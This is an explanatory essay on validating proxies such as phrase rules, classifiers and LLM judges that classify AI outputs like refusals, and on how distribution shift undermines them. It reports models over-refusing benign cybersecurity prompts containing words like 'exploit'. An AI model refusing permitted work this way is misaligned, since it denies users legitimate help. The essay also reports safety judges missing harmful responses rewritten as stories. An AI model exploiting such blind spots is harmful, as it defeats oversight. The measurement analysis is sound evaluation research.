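# Validating Observable Proxies for Classifying AI Outputs Under Distribution Shift

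## What a proxy classifier is and how its errors are counted

Evaluators of AI systems often have to sort large numbers of outputs into categories, such as refusals and answers, harmful and harmless text, or working and broken code. Trained readers do this best, but they are too slow and expensive for hundreds of thousands of outputs. Evaluators therefore use a proxy, a rule or model that categorizes outputs by features that are easy to observe. One of the simplest proxies labels a chatbot's response a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot", and an answer otherwise.

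Rules of this kind are still used on a large scale. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) used one to study how readily 82 language models comply with requests they ought to refuse. The models were given 2,622 prompts, which produced about 215,000 responses. A response counted as a refusal if it contained any of 30 listed phrases, if it was shorter than ten characters, or if the model's provider had blocked it. Everything else counted as compliance. The rule is attractive because it is free, runs instantly and always gives the same result. However, Helm and colleagues note that a response can contain a refusal phrase and still comply, and that a refusal in unusual words may contain none of the 30 phrases.

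Other proxies require more resources and use more of the text. A trained text classifier learns from labelled examples to give each text a probability of belonging to the category. A judge is a language model that reads an output and returns a verdict or a score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists a judge's inputs as the item to assess, a criterion such as fluency or safety, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge may assess items singly, in pairs or in longer lists, and may explain its verdict. For code, the usual proxy is an automatic test, which runs the program and compares the result with the expected one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites a developer that presented its model's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, as a proxy for "agentic coding", the ability to carry out software work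 with some independence.

All of these use features of the output, while the category is usually a judgement about what the output does. "I cannot recommend this recipe highly enough" contains the phrase but is not a refusal. A response that politely changes the subject withholds the requested help without using any such phrase. The phrase rule works as well as it does because certain wordings and refusals tend to occur together in the responses of many chatbots, which is an empirical claim that has to be checked.

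The target category is the property one wants to detect, with Z = 1 when an output has it and Z = 0 when it does not. The proxy label, Ẑ, is the value the proxy assigns to an output. Nobody can observe Z directly, so evaluators compare Ẑ with a reference label, which is the best available independent judgement, usually from trained people.

### Counting the errors in 1,000 outputs

Suppose trained readers have labelled 1,000 responses and found 100 refusals. The phrase rule flags 90 of those refusals and 45 of the 900 non-refusals.

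| | Refusal (Z = 1) | Not a refusal (Z = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (Ẑ = 1) | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged (Ẑ = 0) | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are in the category, here 100/1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of outputs in the category that the proxy flags, here 90/100, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of outputs outside the category that the proxy leaves unflagged, here 855/900, or 0.95. Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single column of the table, so adding more refusals of the same sort to the sample would change neither. Precision comes from a row and is the share of flagged outputs that are in the category, here 90/135, or 67%.

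It may seem odd that a rule with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 should be wrong in a third of its flags. The explanation is that the other responses outnumber the refusals nine to one, so that a mere 5% of them comes to 45, half as many as the correct flags. In general, with prevalence p,

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

If 10 of the thousand outputs were refusals instead of 100, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield an average of 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones, a precision of roughly 15%. A precision figure reported without the prevalence is therefore little help in predicting how the proxy will perform elsewhere.

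The rule also overcounts refusals, reporting 135 where the readers found 100, because its 45 false flags outnumber its 10 misses. Anyone who knows the rule's sensitivity and specificity can correct the total, but the correction does not show which flags are false.

Plain accuracy hides most of this. The rule agrees with the readers on 945 of the 1,000 responses, or 94.5%, but a rule that never flags anything would score 90%. Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is harder to inflate. Here it is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. J is also the rate at which the rule flags refusals minus the rate at which it flags everything else, or 0.90 − 0.05. A proxy that flags at random flags both groups at the same rate, so its J is 0, as is the J of a rule that flags everything or nothing. A perfect proxy has a J of 1.

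J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which few users would agree with. A team that screens for rare and dangerous outputs may accept many false flags to avoid one miss, while a team that publishes refusal rates mostly wants the total to be accurate.

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

The phrase rule gives a yes or a no. Trained classifiers and many judges give a score, so someone has to pick a threshold above which the proxy flags an output. Raising the threshold usually increases specificity and lowers sensitivity. The AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random output in the category scores higher than a random one outside it, with ties counting half. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

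For example, a proxy might give three refusals scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four other responses scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve pairs of one refusal and one other response, the refusal has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the proxy correctly flags two of the three refusals and wrongly flags one of the four other responses. If every score is halved, the order stays the same and so does the AUC. But no score now exceeds 0.5, so the proxy flags nothing, and its sensitivity and J both fall to 0.

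A high AUC means that some threshold may separate the groups well. Checking whether the threshold in use does so requires a table of errors at that threshold. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly note that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not suit the context or the consequences of a mistake. For a proxy that outputs only yes or no, the AUC does describe how well the rule in use separates the groups, because it equals (1 + J)/2, or 0.925 for the phrase rule in the table.

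### Reliability and validity

The table contains 55 mistakes. If the evaluators rerun the phrase rule on the same responses, they will get the same 55, because the rule is deterministic. In measurement theory terms, the rule has perfect reliability (it gives the same verdicts each time) but imperfect validity (its verdict does not always support the claim people base on it). Chehbouni and colleagues link reliability to random errors, which vary from one application of a procedure to the next, and validity to systematic errors, which push results in a consistent direction.

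*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates the difference with height. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus some error, and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the truth. But on dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, and averaging these self-reports won't remove the error. Likewise, asking a judge for its verdict ten times and taking the majority helps if the verdict varies between runs. If the judge consistently mistakes an apologetic tone for a refusal, the majority verdict will vary less than a single verdict but be just as wrong.

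Low reliability is still a warning sign. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years of experience who received 6 points out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching hardly changes that fast, so something other than teaching was moving the score. But reliability is also easier to test than validity because it requires no reference labels, and this seems to have shaped the research. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, work on judges has focused on their consistency across repeated runs and small prompt changes, and has left their validity comparatively unexplored.

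*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible, with a continuum in between. Two phrase lists that share most of their entries will agree whether or not either is a good proxy. Agreement between a phrase list and trained readers who have never seen the list is much stronger evidence of validity. Two judges built on related language models presumably fall somewhere in between, since they may make the same errors.

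### Criteria, constructs and claims

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which one can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract and which one can only approach through proxies. For example, mathematical reasoning is a construct, while accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a textbook is a criterion. The wider the gap between what one measures and what one claims, the more evidence the claim requires. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers on the same framework, reduces it to checking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

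For refusals, this distinction is a matter of degree. "The response contains one of thirty phrases" is a criterion, and the phrase rule measures it without error. "The response declines the request" takes some judgement, but readers with clear instructions can mostly make it. "The model is safe" is a construct, and much more abstract than the other two. Passing a test suite similarly differs from being "correct code", because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include.

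The idea of construct validity comes from Cronbach and Meehl's (1955) work on tests of traits such as anxiety, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They held that it becomes necessary whenever investigators accept no available criterion as entirely adequate. Even an expert's rating may be a poor criterion. In one example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is hardly better evidence than the test being checked. Their remedy is to work out what else should be true if the test measures the trait, and then check whether it is. They imagine a test that correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, but negligibly with social class or vocational aim. The negligible correlations matter as much as the high ones because they count against the alternative explanation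 that the test measures academic ambition.

In *Construct Validity*, a lecture for economists who use AI to generate data, Dell and Rambachan (2026) express the requirements for a valid measure as inequalities. A candidate measure's correlation with related quantities must be above a stated minimum, and its correlation with distinct quantities must be below a stated maximum. It must also differ by a minimum margin between groups that ought to differ. Researchers keep every candidate that passes and report the range of final results those candidates produce. For a refusal proxy, they might require that it flag far more responses to dangerous requests than to requests for recipes, and limit how closely its verdicts track response length. The method depends on the quality of the comparison measures, and Dell and Rambachan prefer a few well-measured requirements to many doubtful ones.

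A proxy can accurately measure its literal target and still fail to measure the construct. Jacobs and Wallach describe models that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The models used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need for care. But cost also reflects access to care, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the error came from using cost to represent need.

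So it makes little sense to call a proxy valid without saying what it is valid for. Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and add that some inferences from a test can be valid while others are not. Like Jacobs and Wallach, they treat validity as a matter of degree.

The phrase list of Helm and colleagues is an example. They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each of 38,947 of the responses gave substantive help with the request. The phrase rule classified 51.3% of these responses as compliant, while the judge classified 22.6% as compliant. The average gap per model was 28.8 percentage points, almost exactly the gap between the two overall figures, so the phrase rule must have given the higher figure for practically every model. Yet the two proxies ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87,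 where 1 would mean an identical order. Helm and colleagues conclude that their results about rankings hold under either proxy, and they report both wherever absolute levels matter.

That division is sensible, with two reservations. Neither proxy is a reference label, so the order could be wrong even though both agree on it. Part of the gap between them may also not be error, because they represent slightly different categories. The phrase rule counts a rambling response that neither refuses nor helps as compliance, while the judge counts it as non-compliance. Still, there is some support here for saying that one model complies more often than another, but very little for saying that a model complies with half of such requests.

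Validity also depends on the setting. The evaluators measured the phrase rule's sensitivity of 0.90 in the table on particular models, prompts and outputs, which make up the validation setting. People then rely on the rule's classifications in a use setting, perhaps with a newer model that declines in different words. A distribution shift is any difference between the two settings in the distribution of outputs, the distribution of categories or the relation between outputs and categories. After a shift, the measured error rates may no longer hold. Using the rule can itself cause a shift. Dell and Rambachan call construct validity "use-contingent" because a measure that was valid as a passive description may stop being valid once decisions depend on it and people adjust their behaviour to it.

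## Why a proxy stops tracking its category when the setting changes

An error rate measured in one setting may not hold in another because a text's wording depends on more than its category. Whether a chatbot declines a request affects the words of its response, but so do the style its developer trained into it, the phrasing of the request, the topic, and any safety instructions in the prompt. The phrase rule checks only whether certain words occur, so it tracks refusals as long as declining is the main reason those words occur and most refusals contain them. Either condition can fail in a new setting even if the rule stays the same.

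Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe the same structure in film reviews. Both the reviewer's opinion and the film's genre shape the text. A model that predicts star ratings may therefore change its prediction when someone swaps a comedy actor's name for a romance actor's, although the opinion is the same. Genre and rating can be correlated in a dataset because of a common cause, for instance if fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than horror fans do. They can also be correlated because of how the data was selected. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will look better than it is. Selecting outputs by how the proxy classifies them can also create such a correlation. The next dataset may lack the correlation between genre and rating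 even though opinions shape reviews just as before.

Veitch and colleagues require a predictor to give the same prediction when something irrelevant changes and all else stays fixed. They prove that where the category is a cause of the text, any predictor that meets this requirement is independent of the irrelevant factor among texts of the same category. A refusal proxy that met it would have the same sensitivity and specificity for curt models as for chatty ones, and for questions about chemistry as for those about cooking. Most proxies probably fall well short of this, so their measured sensitivity is an average over whatever styles and topics happened to be in the validation sample.

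### Refusals become rarer

In the simplest change, refusals and other responses keep their usual wording and only their proportions differ. P(Z) changes, while P(Ẑ | Z) does not. With sensitivity at 0.90 and specificity at 0.95, the phrase rule would give these results on 1,000 outputs:

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Refusal rate by the rule's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
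| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | 5.9% |

The bottom row is the earlier case of 10 refusals in 1,000 outputs, a rate an evaluator might see after moving from a test set of dangerous requests to ordinary traffic. Prevalence affects both the rule's precision and the direction of the error in the total. The rule overstates the refusal rate when the true rate is below one third and understates it when the true rate is above one third.

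Prevalence can change for mundane reasons, such as a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) identified the prompts that each of seven models refused when it always chose its most likely next word. When they raised the temperature to 2.0, only 84% to 98% of the responses to those prompts were still coherent refusals, depending on the model.

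It is less common for prevalence alone to change. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that this requires the distribution of texts within each category to stay the same, which is hard to meet or verify in practice. In one of their examples, ecologists count broad groups of plankton, and a group often grows because one species within it has multiplied, which changes what a typical member looks like. If a new chatbot refuses more often because it has begun to decline medical questions, and it words those refusals differently, prevalence and sensitivity will change together.

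### Refusals use different words

A model can refuse as often as before but in another style, in which case P(Ẑ | Z) changes. Let S stand for the style of a response. Sensitivity is then an average over styles, weighted by how common each style is among refusals:

P(Ẑ = 1 | Z = 1) = Σₛ P(Ẑ = 1 | Z = 1, S = s) × P(S = s | Z = 1).

Suppose the phrase rule catches 98% of refusals that use a stock apology and 18% of those that do not. If 90% of refusals use the apology, sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90. If a newer model apologises in only half its refusals, sensitivity falls to 0.58. With 100 refusals in 1,000 outputs and specificity still at 0.95, the rule flags 58 refusals and 45 other responses. The total of 103 is much closer to the true count of 100 than the earlier 135 was, even though the rule now misses 42 refusals instead of 10.

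Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, isolated the effect of style by changing almost nothing else. They took 100 responses that human annotators had labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New annotations, made without sight of the original labels, matched those labels for at least 99% of the responses in each style. Eiras and colleagues then ran four judges that specialise in safety. Bulleted lists made little difference, but stories made a good deal:

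| Judge | Sensitivity: original, story | Specificity: original, story | Youden's J: original, story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.88, 0.64 | 0.78, 0.86 | 0.66, 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.96 | 0.40, 0.26 |
| WildGuard | 0.98, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.94 | 0.86, 0.82 |
| LLaMA Guard | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.82 | 0.84, 0.80 |

Three judges flagged fewer harmful and harmless stories, while LLaMA Guard flagged slightly more harmful stories and more harmless ones. J barely falls for WildGuard and LLaMA Guard, so their results look much like a moved threshold. The HarmBench judge separates harmful stories from harmless ones less well. With only 50 responses in each group, a difference of 0.02 is a single response, but the HarmBench judge's misses rose from 6 to 18, which is hard to explain by chance.

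Phrase lists vary at least as much between settings. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human consensus on 90.0% of responses to XSTest, a widely used set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts for studying excessive refusal. The comparison left out responses on which the annotators disagreed, which presumably raised the figure. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports a phrase rule that recognised every compliant response in a hand-labelled set of 50, but only 36% of the refusals. The rule's overall accuracy of 68% implies that it found 9 of 25 refusals, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 55%, which is poor even at the upper end. The two studies used different responses and probably different phrase lists, so the gap does not measure the effect of style alone. Even so, a good result for phrase matching in one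 study guarantees little about how well it will work in another.

Howard and colleagues addressed this problem by learning additional refusal openings separately for each model. They collected refusals that a standard list had missed and kept the openings that rarely appeared in other responses. Such a list should suit its model better than a general one, but it will need redoing when the model changes.

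Style becomes a bigger problem when it differs between the systems being compared. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses string matching to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and cites an earlier check of the method against three human annotators. In a further test on Google's Gemma model, string matching usually gave higher rates than the judge LlamaGuard-3 for versions with further training. It gave a lower rate, 0.4% against 3.2%, for the base model, which has not learned to answer like a chatbot. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* attributes this to base models not reliably producing the standard refusal phrases. If so, string matching exaggerates how much the extra training increased over-refusal, because part of the measured increase comes from the model learning the phrases. But LlamaGuard-3 is also a proxy, so the correct rates cannot be determined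 from this comparison.

### Something else produces the words

False flags become more common when something other than refusing puts the feature into ordinary answers, which raises P(Ẑ = 1 | Z = 0). This is also a change in P(Ẑ | Z), but it deserves separate treatment because the new cause is often what an experiment is testing.

Some phrase lists are especially likely to misclassify outputs when the prompts change. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) measures refusals of harmless requests with a list that includes "legally", "illegal", "creativity", "OpenAI" and "awesome coffee". A helpful answer about tenancy law would probably count as a refusal. Such entries may cause almost no errors on a test set of arithmetic questions but make the measurement useless on one of legal questions.

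Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, found a severe case in their own earlier work, which compared defences for models that read both images and text. One defence placed a fixed safety instruction before the user's question. Another, the rationale prompt, told the model to reason step by step about whether the request was safe, including whether it asked for harmful, illegal or unethical content. A third ran the model on five noisy copies of the image. The seven configurations, which they applied to eight open models, also included combinations of these defences, a simpler safety prompt and no defence.

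The evaluators scored refusals with a keyword rule whose list included the bare words "harmful", "unsafe" and "unethical". A model that followed the defence's rationale prompt would often write that a question was "not harmful, illegal, or unethical" and then answer it. The rule counted these answers as refusals because the prompt had led the model to use words on the list.

To find out how large the error was, Nutfullin and colleagues re-examined 28,000 stored responses to harmless questions about images, 500 for each pairing of a model with a configuration. The keyword rule had flagged 7,532 of them, or 27%. They estimated the true number of refusals in four steps:

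1. They counted 31 direct system refusals separately, 27 of which contained no keyword at all.
2. They discarded responses that were empty or shorter than ten characters.
3. They gave a judge, a language model of Anthropic's Haiku family, all 7,528 remaining flagged responses and a systematic tenth of the unflagged ones, which came to 2,016. The judge labelled each response a refusal, an answer or garbage.
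4. They scaled up the refusals in the unflagged sample to represent all the unflagged responses, added the others, and divided by the estimated number of usable responses.

Labelling every flagged response makes sense because the dispute was about the flags. The sample of unflagged responses is also needed because the estimate would otherwise miss refusals that lacked a keyword. Sampling only a tenth of them reduces the labelling but makes the estimate less precise, because each refusal in the sample represents about ten.

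The result was about 138 refusals, a pooled rate of 0.52%. The keyword rule had counted 54.6 times as many. The judge classed 7,376 of the flagged responses as answers, so the flags had a precision of about 2% at most. Precision was low partly because refusals were rare. Even a rule with a specificity of 0.95 would have very low precision at a prevalence of 0.5%, but it would have flagged about 1,400 responses, far fewer than the keyword rule did.

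Of those 7,376 false flags, 6,648 came from the three configurations, out of seven, that included the rationale prompt. These three produced 12,000 responses, so the rule wrongly flagged about 55% of their responses and under 5% of the rest. When Nutfullin and colleagues sorted the false flags from these configurations by cause, 96.2% matched the fixed wording of the rationale prompt. Other false flags came from phrases such as "I cannot determine", which expressed a limit on what the model could see, and "I can't believe", which came from one of the answer options.

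The error is so damaging because it is concentrated in some configurations. If the true prevalence is p, the share of outputs that a proxy flags is sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). When two arms of an experiment share the same sensitivity and specificity, the difference between their flagged shares is J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) times the true difference in prevalence, which is too small but has the right sign. This no longer holds if specificity differs between the arms. With almost no refusals in either arm and false-flag rates of 55% and 5%, the keyword rule would show refusals rising by about 50 percentage points under the rationale prompt, even though the prompt might have had no effect. Collecting more responses would make this estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

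The same mechanism can make a defence look more effective than it is on harmful prompts, where evaluators take a refusal as evidence of safety. Combining the two safety prompts raised the keyword-based safety score in 27 of 32 model and test set pairings. Some of that increase may reflect safer behaviour, but Nutfullin and colleagues cannot tell how much because they have only the totals for those tests, not the responses.

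Their corrected estimate also has weaknesses. It relies on a single judge, which was given only the first 1,500 characters of each response and not the question. When the judge labelled 580 responses twice, its two labels agreed 95.3% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly all responses are answers. Agreement on refusals alone was 18.2%, and 16% in a subset of 420 responses from one model. If agreement on refusals is defined in the usual way, the figures for the full set imply that the judge labelled 3 responses as refusals both times and gave different labels to 27. For individual pairings of model and configuration, sampling uncertainty alone reaches 10.92%, and two pairings had no unflagged sample to estimate from.

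The figure of 138 could therefore be off by a considerable factor, and small differences between configurations mean little. The conclusion that the 7,532 flags were mostly false is much safer, because it would be wrong only if the judge had missed the great majority of real refusals. Nutfullin and colleagues cite the 95.3% agreement as evidence that it had not, but this is not very convincing, since a judge can repeat a mistake. The match between the false flags and the wording of the rationale prompt is better evidence because it does not depend on the judge being consistent.

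### The same text deserves a different label

The category itself can change while the texts and the proxy's results stay the same. This changes P(Z | X), where X is the full text. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example in which the correct label for the same chest X-ray changes. Radiologists might have labelled certain patchy opacities as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

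With refusals, the change usually comes from differences in how people define them. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) measures false refusals with two benchmarks, FalseReject and XSTest. The FalseReject score adds safe partial compliance with a harmless request to full compliance, while the XSTest score adds partial rejection to full rejection. A response that helps with half of a harmless request can therefore count as a success on FalseReject and a failure on XSTest.

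Changing the definition of a category can have a large effect on a proxy's measured performance. Suppose that 60 of the 900 non-refusals in the original example were partial refusals, and that the phrase rule flagged 30 of them. If the definition now includes partial refusals, there are 160 refusals, of which the rule flags 120. Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.75, specificity rises from 0.95 to 0.98, and precision rises from 67% to 89%. Whether the proxy is now better or worse depends on which of these measures matters most for its intended use.

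New behaviour can expose a previously unnoticed gap in a category's definition. *INSEP* (2026) compares a keyword matcher with a judge on responses to 500 harmful prompts under each of two defences. They agreed on 88% of the responses under one defence but only 65% under the other, ART. Many responses under ART professed not to understand the request but offered to help anyway. The judge labelled 163 of these evasive and recorded them as refusals, while the keyword matcher found no refusal phrase in them. According to *INSEP*, such a reply is not a refusal as the judge's instructions define it. However, someone who wants to know whether the user received harmful help may still want to group it with refusals. Better phrase matching would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what belongs in the category.

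### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Machine learning has standard names for these changes, based on which parts of the joint distribution of texts and categories stay fixed. González and colleagues set out the three main ones. In label shift, which they call prior probability shift, P(Z) changes and P(X | Z) stays fixed. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Z | X) stays fixed. In concept shift, both P(Z | X) and P(X | Z) change. Label shift is also called "prevalence shift" or "target shift", and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines concept shift more narrowly, with P(X) fixed. It also lists sub-population shift, in which the data are a mixture of groups whose proportions change. A move from apologetic refusals to blunt ones fits this description well.

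| What happens | What changes for the proxy | Closest standard name |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals become rarer | Precision, but not sensitivity or specificity | Label shift |
| Refusals use different words | Mainly sensitivity | Covariate shift |
| Safety instructions put refusal words into answers | Mainly specificity | Covariate shift |
| Evaluators redefine refusal | Potentially all error rates | Concept shift |

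The term "covariate shift" fits poorly here because whether it applies depends on the choice of X. If X is the full text of a response, a reader can still tell whether it is a refusal, so P(Z | X) does not change. But the proxy uses only a fragment of the text, and the relation between that fragment and the category does change. Tasche (2022) proves in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that reducing X to a simpler feature preserves label shift but generally does not preserve covariate shift.

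A proxy's output depends only on the text, so the share of each category that it flags stays fixed if the distribution of texts within that category does. But precision is an average over all the flagged texts, weighted by how common each text is. For example, a proxy might flag just two kinds of response, "I cannot help with that", which is always a refusal, and "I cannot recommend this highly enough", which never is. Precision is 67% when the first is twice as common as the second, but falls to 20% when the second becomes four times as common as the first, although neither sentence has changed its category. An evaluator who diagnosed covariate shift and carried the old precision over to the new setting would get the wrong figure.

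The definitions of label shift and covariate shift can also overlap. González and colleagues point out that when every text belongs to its category with certainty, a change in prevalence alone satisfies both. Such certainty is normal for refusals, which readers can mostly recognise from the text. González and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by requiring that P(X | Z) also change in covariate shift. Stating whether sensitivity, specificity, prevalence or the definition has changed is usually more informative than naming the shift, though this can be hard to establish without fresh labels.

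### Shortcuts that ordinary testing cannot expose

A person can read a phrase list and guess what might go wrong, but a trained classifier or judge uses features that nobody chose. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines "shortcuts" as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In the paper's simplest example, a neural network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns location instead of shape, so it does very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions vary.

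At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also give the right answers on more pictures of the same kind, so testing on those cannot show which rule a classifier has learned. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

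Language models can learn shortcuts from very few examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256 harmful queries with responses that explained the problem. Only the roughly 51 responses whose query contained a chosen keyword included an explicit refusal statement. The experiment used five versions of the training data, each with its own keyword. Because all 256 queries were harmful, the keyword carried no information about harm. But when tested on harmless queries that looked harmful, the models complied less often if the query contained their keyword and about as often as before if it did not.

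There is also evidence of the same thing in existing models, though it is less well controlled. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which uses prompts from a sanctioned cyber defense competition, models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts with equivalent meaning but no such terms. A judge built on one of these models may well treat the same vocabulary as a sign of harm.

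Labelled validation data may not reveal that a proxy relies on a shortcut. If all 100 refusals in a validation set contain an apology and none of the 900 other responses does, a proxy that detects declining and one that detects apologies will both have perfect sensitivity and specificity. If half the refusals in a new setting contain no apology, and a tenth of the other responses apologise for an earlier mistake, the apology detector's sensitivity will fall to 0.50 and its specificity to 0.90. Adding a million examples like the first thousand to the validation set would not have distinguished the two proxies, but adding a few refusals without apologies and a few apologetic answers would have.

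In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument for embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent texts. Researchers often treat the distance between two embeddings as a measure of qualities such as novelty or creativity. Li and colleagues suppose that each text is generated jointly by a construct c, such as novelty, and by nuisance factors, such as topic and style. They then ask whether a method given only the texts can recover c.

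If the construct c and a single nuisance factor s are independent standard normal variables, then so are c′ = (c + s)/√2 and s′ = (c − s)/√2. A generator that takes c′ and s′, converts them back to c and s, and then writes the text as the original generator would produces the same texts with the same probabilities. The texts therefore contain no evidence that favours c over c′. Yet a measure that captured c′ perfectly would have a correlation of 0.71 with both the construct and the nuisance factor. Other rotations give other mixtures of c and s that are equally consistent with the texts.

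The proof covers learning without labels and assumes normally distributed factors, so it does not apply directly to a phrase rule or to a classifier trained on labelled refusals. Labels make it possible to tell c from c′ if style varies independently of the category in the sample. The two become hard to tell apart again when style and category are correlated in the labelled sample, as apologies and refusals were. Li and colleagues therefore reject the argument that a high correlation with human labels is sufficient. They say a correlation of 0.7 could come entirely from a nuisance factor.

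Their own demonstration, a proxy for gratitude built from the embeddings of short online comments, shows how hard the two can be to separate in real data. Topic features accounted for 78% of the variation in the proxy, while length and punctuation accounted for only 2%. The nuisance features alone predicted the human labels with an AUC of 0.966, and adding the proxy raised this to 0.983. It is debatable whether the topic features are a nuisance here, because the word "thanks" is both topic vocabulary and the usual way to express gratitude, so these figures don't establish that the proxy mostly measures topic. The proxy's mistakes are more informative. For example, it scored a sarcastic thank-you for being ungrateful as grateful.

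Few researchers appear to check for this. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that proposed measures of social concepts in text. They judged that 11 gave only partial evidence that the measure was distinct from nuisance factors such as topic and style, and the other 6 gave none. Human labels can also contain the same shortcut as the proxy. Li and colleagues give the example of a toxicity classifier that agrees with its annotators because both treat African American English as a sign of toxicity. Such a proxy would pass any test against those annotators' labels, even on new data, as long as the annotators kept making the same mistake.

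## Defining the category and labelling a reference sample

A sensitivity of 0.90 for refusals means little unless we know which responses the readers counted as refusals. Two readers who understand the word may still disagree about a response that apologises and then helps. If evaluators do not decide such cases before labelling, their reference labels will mix several definitions, and some of the proxy's apparent mistakes will come from those differing definitions.

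### Turning a loose category into a rule

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime. A flat "I can't help with that" is easy to label, but many responses fall between that and full cooperation. The label also depends on whether the category is "refusal" or "harmful answer", which are not opposites:

| Response | Refusal? | Harmful answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A flat "I can't help with that" | Yes | No |
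| A warning about the law, then full instructions | No | Yes |
| General background without the practical details | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Menacing talk with no usable content | No | No |
| The request repeated back | Depends on the rule | No |

Labellers will probably agree more often if they answer several narrow questions about each response instead of a single broad one. For example:

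1. Does the response decline all or part of the request?
2. Does it provide any of the requested information?
3. Is that information specific enough to act on?
4. Is it correct?

A fixed rule then converts the answers into labels. A response might count as a refusal if it declines and provides none of the information, and as a harmful answer if it provides information that is specific and correct. Under this rule, a warning followed by full instructions is a harmful answer, while general background after "I can't go into detail" is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. When two labellers disagree on a label, their answers show which question they answered differently.

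In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ask similar questions in a fixed order. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. They call a response "rejective" if it declines and contains nothing harmful, "irrelevant" if it is about something else, "unhelpful" if it is too superficial to use, and "incorrect" if it is wrong or impractical. Only a response that passes all four checks is "successful". The first three checks require careful reading, but the fourth may require an expert, because a layperson can easily mistake confident nonsense for working instructions.

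Keeping the separate answers also lets researchers change the definition without labelling everything again. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) describe each text by its topic and level of severity, and a policy specifies which combinations count as unsafe. If the policy changes, researchers can compute the new labels from the recorded topics and severities.

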